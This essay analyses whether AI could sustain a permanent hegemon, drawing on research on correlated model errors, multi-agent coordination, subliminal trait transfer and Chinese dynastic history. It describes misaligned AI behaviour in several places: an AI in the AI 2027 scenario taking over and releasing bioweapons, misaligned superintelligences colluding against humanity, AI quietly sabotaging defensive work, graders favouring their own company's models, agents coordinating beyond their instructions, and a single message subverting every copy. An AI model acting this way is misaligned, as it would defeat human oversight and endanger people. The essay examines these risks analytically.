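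For a ruler who uses AI, the main danger is in inspection. If an official misses 10% of frauds and an independent inspector also misses 10%, only 1% get past both. If the inspector misses the same frauds as the official, 10% still get through. Kim and colleagues found this problem when they used one model to grade others. The grader marked wrong answers as right if it would have made the same mistake, and it especially overrated models from its own company.

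Shared judgement can also produce uniform results without anyone planning them. Kim and colleagues simulated companies that each ranked job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 companies ranked at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interviews. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor match for the job, but others may have in effect faced a single employer, even though the 20 companies had no agreement to reject them and no common interest in doing so.

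### What happens when agents work together

In 2025, teams of AI agents often worked badly together, even when every agent ran on the same model. Mert Cemri and colleagues studied more than 1,600 records of work by seven multi-agent systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) and sorted the failures into 14 types. Roughly a third of the failures came from how the agents dealt with one another. Agents withheld information that a teammate needed, ignored what another agent said, or guessed instead of asking. Most of the rest came from poor system design or from not checking the result.

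Whether a team of AI agents does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task. In December 2025, researchers from Google, MIT and elsewhere compared single agents with several kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. On financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39–70% worse. Agents that shared the same weights still had to work to explain things to one another.

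These teams had become much larger by September 2026. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents, running on an unreleased model, which found a "singularity" in the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow. A singularity is a point where the equations break down. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* says the agents worked largely autonomously for 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work by one person. No human organisation could recruit and brief 10,000 equally trained mathematicians in a week.

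OpenAI says its staff organised some of the agents' work by suggesting different versions of the problem to separate groups, so that some looked for a proof that the equations always behave well and others for a counterexample. Nearly 100 agents also spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which leave out friction within the fluid, and also solved a long-standing problem about those equations.

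This is strong evidence that thousands of agents can pursue one goal, but mathematics is an unusually favourable case. A computer can check a proof, so the agents did not have to trust one another's work, and none of them stood to lose if another group succeeded. A government cannot check a budget or a peace treaty in the same way. Its departments also have conflicting responsibilities, and copies of one model would take on those conflicts if they did the departments' jobs.

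Agents can also organise without instructions. In another OpenAI exercise in 2026, about 1,200 of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work independently found one another on a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Such coordination may serve a purpose that the agents' owner never chose. Still, those 1,200 were at most about 6% of the total, far from every copy acting together.

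### One fault in every copy

Identical systems are easy to command partly because they respond in the same way, but this also makes them easy to attack. An enemy who finds a message that makes one copy ignore its orders can send it to all the others. That one message might be enough to subvert a whole army of copies, whereas bribing a human army requires winning over many different officers. Differences in the copies' instructions and memory would give some protection, but would also make them less united.

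Ordinary software has already failed like this. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital treatment. The computers belonged to thousands of otherwise unrelated organisations that all ran the company's software.

Faults may also pass between related models in ways that are hard to detect. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those lists. This second copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of its answers, up from 12% before the training, although the lists never mentioned animals. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins. If an organisation's AI copies were trained on one another's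 output, a bad trait could therefore spread along with useful knowledge, and people reading the shared data might find nothing wrong with it.

An AI power could protect itself by using several models with different training, as a careful government keeps its auditors separate from its tax collectors. But it would have to coordinate systems that might not share goals, and would lose some of the unity that was supposed to make it stronger than a state. The studies of correlated errors suggest that it might not gain much protection either, unless its developers deliberately made the models different.

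## How long an AI hegemon would last and whether several AI powers would be safer

A hegemon that could never fall would be far more dangerous than one that ruled for a few generations. In China, every dynasty fell. The political scientist Yuhua Wang, in *What Can the Chinese Communist Party Learn from Chinese Emperors?*, counts 49 dynasties between 221 BC and 1911. They lasted 70 years on average, and the longest, the Tang, lasted 289. The average is low partly because the count includes small states that ruled at the same time. (Forty-nine dynasties of 70 years make about 3,400 years, but the whole period is only about 2,130 years long.)

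### How emperors lost power

Wang also records how 282 emperors left the throne:

| What ended the reign | Emperors | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural death | 152 | 54 |
| Killing or removal by elites | 76 | 27 |
| Civil war | 32 | 11 |
| Foreign war | 7 | 2 |
| Murder by a son or concubine | 6 | 2 |
| Other, such as accidents and poisonous elixirs | 9 | 3 |

Elites inside the regime were the main danger to Chinese emperors, removing more than ten times as many as foreign enemies did. But counting rulers understates the effect of invasion on dynasties, because a conquest that destroys a whole dynasty may remove only its last emperor. The last Ming emperor hanged himself in 1644 as Chinese rebels entered Beijing, so his death counts as part of a civil war, although the Manchus ultimately took the throne.

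Emperors who had named an heir were also 64% less likely to lose the throne by force. Wang argues that officials who expect to serve the heir for many years have less reason to plot against the present ruler. But secure emperors may have found it easier to name an heir, so the figure probably overstates the benefit. An heir also has a motive to kill the ruler, which scholars call the "crown prince problem".

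*The Rise and Fall of Imperial China* (Wang, 2022) links the longer survival of emperors to the weakening of their state. Coups toppled five of the last twelve Tang emperors. From the Song onwards emperors were much safer, and by the eighteenth century the average reign was almost 20 years. But taxes fell from over 15% of the economy in the early Song to almost 1% under the Qing. Wang argues that weaker ties among officials explain both trends, because officials who know and trust one another can build a strong state but can also overthrow its ruler. Wang calls this the "sovereign's dilemma".

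The Tang elite consisted of a few hundred intermarried noble clans. In the 880s the rebel Huang Chao, a salt merchant, captured their cities and killed most of them. Later emperors used the exams to recruit men from scattered localities, who had few ties to each other, and played them off against one another. Wang quotes an eleventh-century minister who advised the emperor to keep people of different opinions at court so that none of them would dare to do wrong. The emperor took this advice, which helped to wreck his tax and military reforms.

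Tackett (2024), in a review of Wang's *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, finds errors in the evidence. The data place many relatives of Tang officials in the provinces where their clans originated, but these families had moved to the capital region generations earlier. Tackett also doubts that the later state was weak. The Qing built one of the largest land empires in history, and could manage on low taxes partly because local elites organised defence and welfare. Estimates of the size of China's economy before 1800 are also rough, so any figure for taxes as a share of the economy is uncertain. The finding that emperors became safer is better supported than the finding that their state declined.

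Communist leaders have worried about the same history. Mao said in 1945 that supervision by the people would let the Party escape the cycle of rise and fall. Xi has added a second answer, "self-reform", according to The East is Read's *Qin Hui on the cyclicality of Chinese history*. Wang wrote in *The Curse of Long-Ruling Autocrats* (2022) that it was too early to tell whether the Chinese state would decline under Xi, but that a country often suffers when its ruler refuses to leave. In the Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power*, Wang says Xi's anti-corruption campaign has broken up networks of officials, who no longer trust each other and avoid new projects that might attract investigators. China's main government budget shrank from about 22% of GDP in 2015 to 16% in 2024, by Finance Ministry figures, but deliberate tax cuts account for much of that.

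### The fall of the Qing

Nearly all these causes combined to bring down the Qing. *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* argues that neither natural disasters nor foreign attacks could have destroyed the dynasty on their own. The population grew fourfold, peaking in the nineteenth century, while the number of elite positions stagnated, so more educated men competed for each one. The government was also running short of money.

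Hong Xiuquan, who had failed the civil service exams four times, led the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, in which at least 20 million people died. The Qing court could not defeat the rebels with its own troops, so it let officials such as Zeng Guofan raise armies in the provinces and pay for them with local taxes on trade. This saved the dynasty but gave provincial leaders soldiers and money of their own. China then lost a war to Japan in 1895, and foreign armies occupied Beijing in 1900. The indemnities China owed for these defeats came to several times the central government's yearly income.

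In 1905 the court abolished the exams that had given ambitious families a reason to support it. In November 1908 the emperor and the dowager empress Cixi, who held the real power, died within a day of each other, leaving a two-year-old on the throne. Soldiers in one of the dynasty's modern units mutinied at Wuchang in October 1911, and most provinces declared independence within two months. The court recalled its most capable general, Yuan Shikai, who negotiated the child's abdication and became president of the new republic.

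Wang blames the emperors for dividing their elites until the state could no longer respond to a crisis, while the structural-demographic study puts more weight on population and competition for government posts. In both accounts, people the dynasty had trained and armed finally overthrew it.

### Which of these causes would apply to AI

**Succession** would still be a problem for any state or company run by people, because somebody would have to inherit control of even the best AI. Xi, for example, is 73 and has no obvious successor. An AI system does not age, but it may have to replace itself with a more capable version to stay ahead. It would then have a crown prince problem, because a successor strong enough to protect its position would also be strong enough to disregard its goals. An AI hegemon could avoid this by never building a successor, but only if it had no rivals.

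Revenue would constrain a state less if it owned automated factories. The Qing needed magistrates and local gentry to collect taxes from farmers, whereas this state could fund itself from the factories, much as some governments fund themselves from oil. A company is more vulnerable because it loses its income if customers leave or a supplier refuses to sell it chips. An AI system would need electricity, hardware and repairs, and would depend on people until robots could provide all three.

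**Elite defection** is the threat that AI could change most. If developers made AI officials reliably loyal, a ruler could have a capable, united administration that never plotted, and the sovereign's dilemma would disappear. But the few engineers and security officers who controlled the AI would become a new elite, and a coup might need fewer people than before. Company leaders still depend on their staff. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. That threat would matter much less if AI did the research. An AI system that ruled by itself would not face defection by human officials, but its copies might share a fault that turned them all against its original goals.

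Rebellions often succeed because soldiers change sides or refuse to fire. A state with automated surveillance and armed robots would not have to rely on soldiers' loyalty, and neither would an AI system that commanded such robots. A company normally has no police or army, so it depends on a government to protect its data centres.

Only a power that ruled the whole world would face no threat of invasion. In Levine and Modica's model of conquest, rebels who hold no land rely entirely on the strength of outsiders, so without outsiders they have no chance of taking a first piece of land. Real rebels could still win by subverting the army from within, but the model gives one reason to expect a world hegemon to outlast a regional one.

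A state that only led in AI would still have rivals outside its control. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12–14. Other analysts estimate six to nine months. In *Winning Arms Races*, Gwern asks those who want to race what good it would do to reach AGI first and then stand by while others catch up. To turn a short lead into lasting hegemony, the leader would have to stop its rivals from catching up, probably by force or the threat of it.

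### The argument for permanent lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They assume that developers can align AGI and that the institution already has enough power to defend itself against everyone else. The argument then has three steps:

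1. The institution stores its goals digitally, in many copies, and repairs any copy that differs from the rest.
2. AI systems carry out the goals. They check one another for drift, and can go back to an earlier version or wake an old copy to ask how it would have judged a new case.
3. AI police and soldiers who share the goals prevent revolts, and copies in many places survive local disasters.

The first step is the strongest. Suppose the institution keeps several copies of a file, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. Every year, the institution compares the copies and resets each bit to the majority value. With three copies, a file of a trillion bits would still suffer about three million errors in a million years. With nine copies, an error would require at least five copies of the same bit to flip in the same year, and the chance of even one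 error in the file over those million years would be about one in eight billion. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but in general a few more copies make accidental errors extremely rare.

However, an institution can preserve its data and still change its conduct. The first Ming emperor's list of countries not to invade survived, but his son still invaded Vietnam. If an AI kept its goals in a separate file, backing up that file might be enough. But the goals of today's models, so far as they have any, come from the same weights as everything else they do, so the institution would have to preserve whole AI systems and keep testing how they behave in situations their designers never imagined. Error correction would also preserve any mistake in the original goals.

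New ideas could change the hegemon's goals too. Finnveden and colleagues consider the extreme safeguard of forbidding all reasoning that might change its values, even if this ends progress in philosophy. But new technology keeps raising philosophical questions, such as whether a copy of a mind owns its original's property, and an institution that could not think about them might make terrible decisions. Rivals would take advantage of its mistakes, but a world hegemon has no rivals. Such mistakes would therefore make lock-in worse for the people living under it, but not impossible.

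The argument is persuasive about an AI hegemon that has already eliminated all competition. It doesn't show that such a hegemon will arise, because its premise is a level of dominance that no state in history has achieved.

### Buterin and Kokotajlo on a single AI hegemon

If the first AI hegemon might be permanent, it seems to follow that a careful developer should build a well-aligned one before anyone builds a bad one. Millidge thinks this is largely the stated strategy of the leading Western laboratories.

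*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, the United States races China and loses control of its AI. A system called Consensus-1 takes over, releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and kills almost everyone. In the other, the United States slows down to make its AI's reasoning readable, and humanity survives under the protection of an aligned superintelligence.

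In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, rejects the aim of building one hegemon. He objects that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in buildings.

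Buterin estimates that, in a biological attack, cleaner indoor air might reduce the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate detection of infections by 3, and stronger immune systems by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. That would be just about enough to stop measles, since a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. A tenfold cut, the low end of Buterin's range, would not be enough. But imperfect defences might still deter an AI that already has a strong position, if they made an attack likely to fail at least partly.

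Buterin is also optimistic about computer security, because developers with good AI could find the bugs in their software before releasing it. People could guard against manipulation by using AI that runs on their own devices and acts in their interests. These defences have demanding conditions: local authorities would have to run their own physical security, and the leading AI must not be able to hack all of them at once or control what everyone reads. Buterin argues that building a single hegemon would remove these safeguards and leave people helpless if it turned out to be misaligned. He therefore wants to slow AI down, perhaps through a treaty on advanced hardware, and to spread AI widely enough that nobody gets far ahead.

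Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, shares the worry about relying on one AI hegemon and agrees that opposing open models has become riskier. Kokotajlo also concedes that a real conflict would be messier than the AI 2027 scenario, but expects attack to beat defence. In the scenario's catastrophic ending, nobody learns to make AI loyal in time, so nobody has a loyal AI to defend them. The leader could also merge with its rivals, drive them out of business or sabotage their work before attacking.

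Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind would lose. Several American companies within three months of each other would be more reassuring, provided that at least one had an aligned AI. He doubts this would happen, because the extra alignment work would probably set a careful company back by more than three months. Today's leading companies may well be within three months of each other, but nobody can yet test whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

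Others in the discussion questioned both sides:

- Tom Davidson replied that an AI takeover would need physical infrastructure that takes years to build, so defenders could afford to be six months behind. Davidson takes this as a reason not to merge all AGI projects into one.
- Finnveden warned that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, would probably cooperate against humanity and divide the spoils. Another commenter thought that one of them might instead side with humans in return for a larger share, but humans would have no way to enforce such a deal.
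- Abram Demski doubted that even hundreds of companies would provide much protection if they all trained AI on similar data by similar methods.

Davidson also suggested testing for sabotage by asking a company's AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and comparing its answer with a list from human experts. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo replied that outsiders could already make a similar list of reforms for OpenAI, and that its failure to adopt the best ones would not convince most people that it had bad intentions. The test might catch an obvious omission, but an AI that worked hard on 49 projects and neglected the one that mattered would be hard to accuse.

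Kokotajlo's alternative is international control of AGI, which would be a hegemon only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. A commenter objected that the United States and China can each veto anything the Council does. The two countries could sign a treaty without the Council, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear arms, but they would still have to verify it and bring in other countries.

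The two positions have since moved closer. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, increase transparency and spread power across more companies and countries, all of which Buterin had supported in some form. In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. Because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, slowing the United States would slow China too. This approach avoids waiting for a treaty, but it becomes riskier as Chinese companies learn to advance on their own.

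### Correcting errors and competing for power

Millidge favors several AIs mainly because people could learn from their mistakes. The creators of a single AI ruler have to align it correctly the first time. With many AIs of similar power, a faulty one does limited damage and its developers can improve the next one. Alignment has worked this way so far. Millidge doubts that researchers in 2015 could have aligned GPT-4 without first seeing it or its predecessors, but a few years of trial and error produced methods that worked reasonably well.

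How much several AIs would help depends on whether one bad AI can overwhelm the rest. Suppose each AI has an 80% chance of being aligned, independently of the others:

| Situation | Chance of a good outcome |
| --- | --- |
| One AI rules | 80% |
| Three AIs, and two aligned ones can contain a bad one | 90% |
| Three AIs, and any bad one can destroy the others | 51% |

So three AIs are safer than one if defence is strong, and much more dangerous if attack is strong. If Demski is right that similar training makes AIs fail together, the results move towards 80% in every case, and the number of AIs makes little difference. This comparison leaves out the chance to try again, which favours having several AIs, and the risk of war between aligned AIs with different owners, which favours having one.

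Competition among AIs is the main long-term danger. Even if every AI started out aligned, those that devoted some of their resources to people would grow more slowly than those that spent everything on growth. If two AIs began with equal resources, and one grew by 10% a year while the other gave a tenth of its growth to people and grew by 9%, the second would have 29% of their combined resources after a century and about 1% after five centuries. At growth rates of 100% and 90%, its share would fall to 29% in about 18 years. This resembles Levine and Modica's finding that conflict spreads institutions that produce power, whether or not people live well under them. Enforceable rules could limit this competition, but the AIs or their owners would have to agree on them before the AIs that gave the least to people became too strong to restrain.

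Millidge also points out that good defences protect a misaligned AI from an aligned one, as well as protecting people from a misaligned AI. The measures that prevent a bad hegemon therefore make it harder for a good one to deal with a misaligned AI later.

Some people would reject a single AI ruler even if it were certain to be safe and benevolent, because they object to who would be making the decisions. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over*, a July 2026 blog post by an AI safety researcher, argues that no government, company or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence. It says that the American system has survived for 250 years because of checks and balances, not because every president was wise, and that a model's good character cannot replace democratic decisions. The post acknowledges that the trend is towards concentration, since better AI needs ever larger data centres that few can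 afford.

### Would a Chinese-led outcome be worse?

Many people who would accept one leading AI power want it to be the United States. Comments on the LessWrong post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* give several reasons. American courts, elections and newspapers can expose a dangerous project or stop an official from seizing power with it. Voters can change the government every four years, which would give the country a few chances to change direction while AI transformed the economy. More researchers work on controlling superintelligence in the United States than in China, and staff at American laboratories have resigned in protest over safety. The mass repression in Xinjiang is another reason not to trust Beijing with unlimited power.

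A June 2026 LessWrong essay, *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?*, replies that the Communist Party's worst quality, its obsession with keeping control, might be useful because it gives the party a strong reason to stop any AI that could escape that control. The essay also presents China as more willing than the United States to slow down. Beijing turned away Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale, and publicised court rulings that protect workers whom companies wanted to replace with AI. American laboratories ignored a 2023 call for a six-month pause, and Anthropic dropped a promise not to train models unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures.

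China's refusal of the chips is weak evidence of caution because, as the essay acknowledges, China may have refused them to help its own chipmakers. The essay also describes an American government that intervenes only after a public outcry. But nine days after the essay was published, a US export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. Both governments can evidently stop a company quickly when they want to.

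Knowing when to stop a dangerous AI is harder, and openness matters for this. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about what turned out to be Covid-19. An American engineer who discovered a dangerous AI could go to a newspaper, but the essay accepts that a Chinese engineer would have to tell superiors privately and hope they listened.

The essay found no good evidence for another common worry, that censorship trains Chinese models to deceive. In one comparison of open models, the Chinese model GLM-5 deceived in 14.5% of cases, compared with 47% and 59% for two OpenAI models. But these tests cover ordinary models, and the essay also says that American laboratories put more time into safety.

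If people keep control of superintelligence, the outcome depends on what its owners do with it. Defenders of China point to its campaigns against poverty and inequality, and to the American habit of letting the rich take most of the gains from growth. A commenter on the earlier post answers that Xi opposes what Xi calls "welfarism" and prefers to invest in industry and military strength. Neither country's record is much evidence of how it would share more wealth than any government has ever had.

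The strongest reason to prefer an American-led outcome is that Americans can remove their leaders. That advantage would disappear if an American president or company used AI to escape elections and courts, since a permanent ruler in Washington would be as hard to remove as one in Beijing. A rush to beat China could weaken these checks on power.

The comparison may also be between options that nobody can choose. One commenter suggests that the realistic alternatives are China reaching AGI three to six months after the United States or six to twelve months after. That choice would determine how long the United States had AGI to itself, but it would determine which country ruled the world only if the United States used the extra months to stop China.
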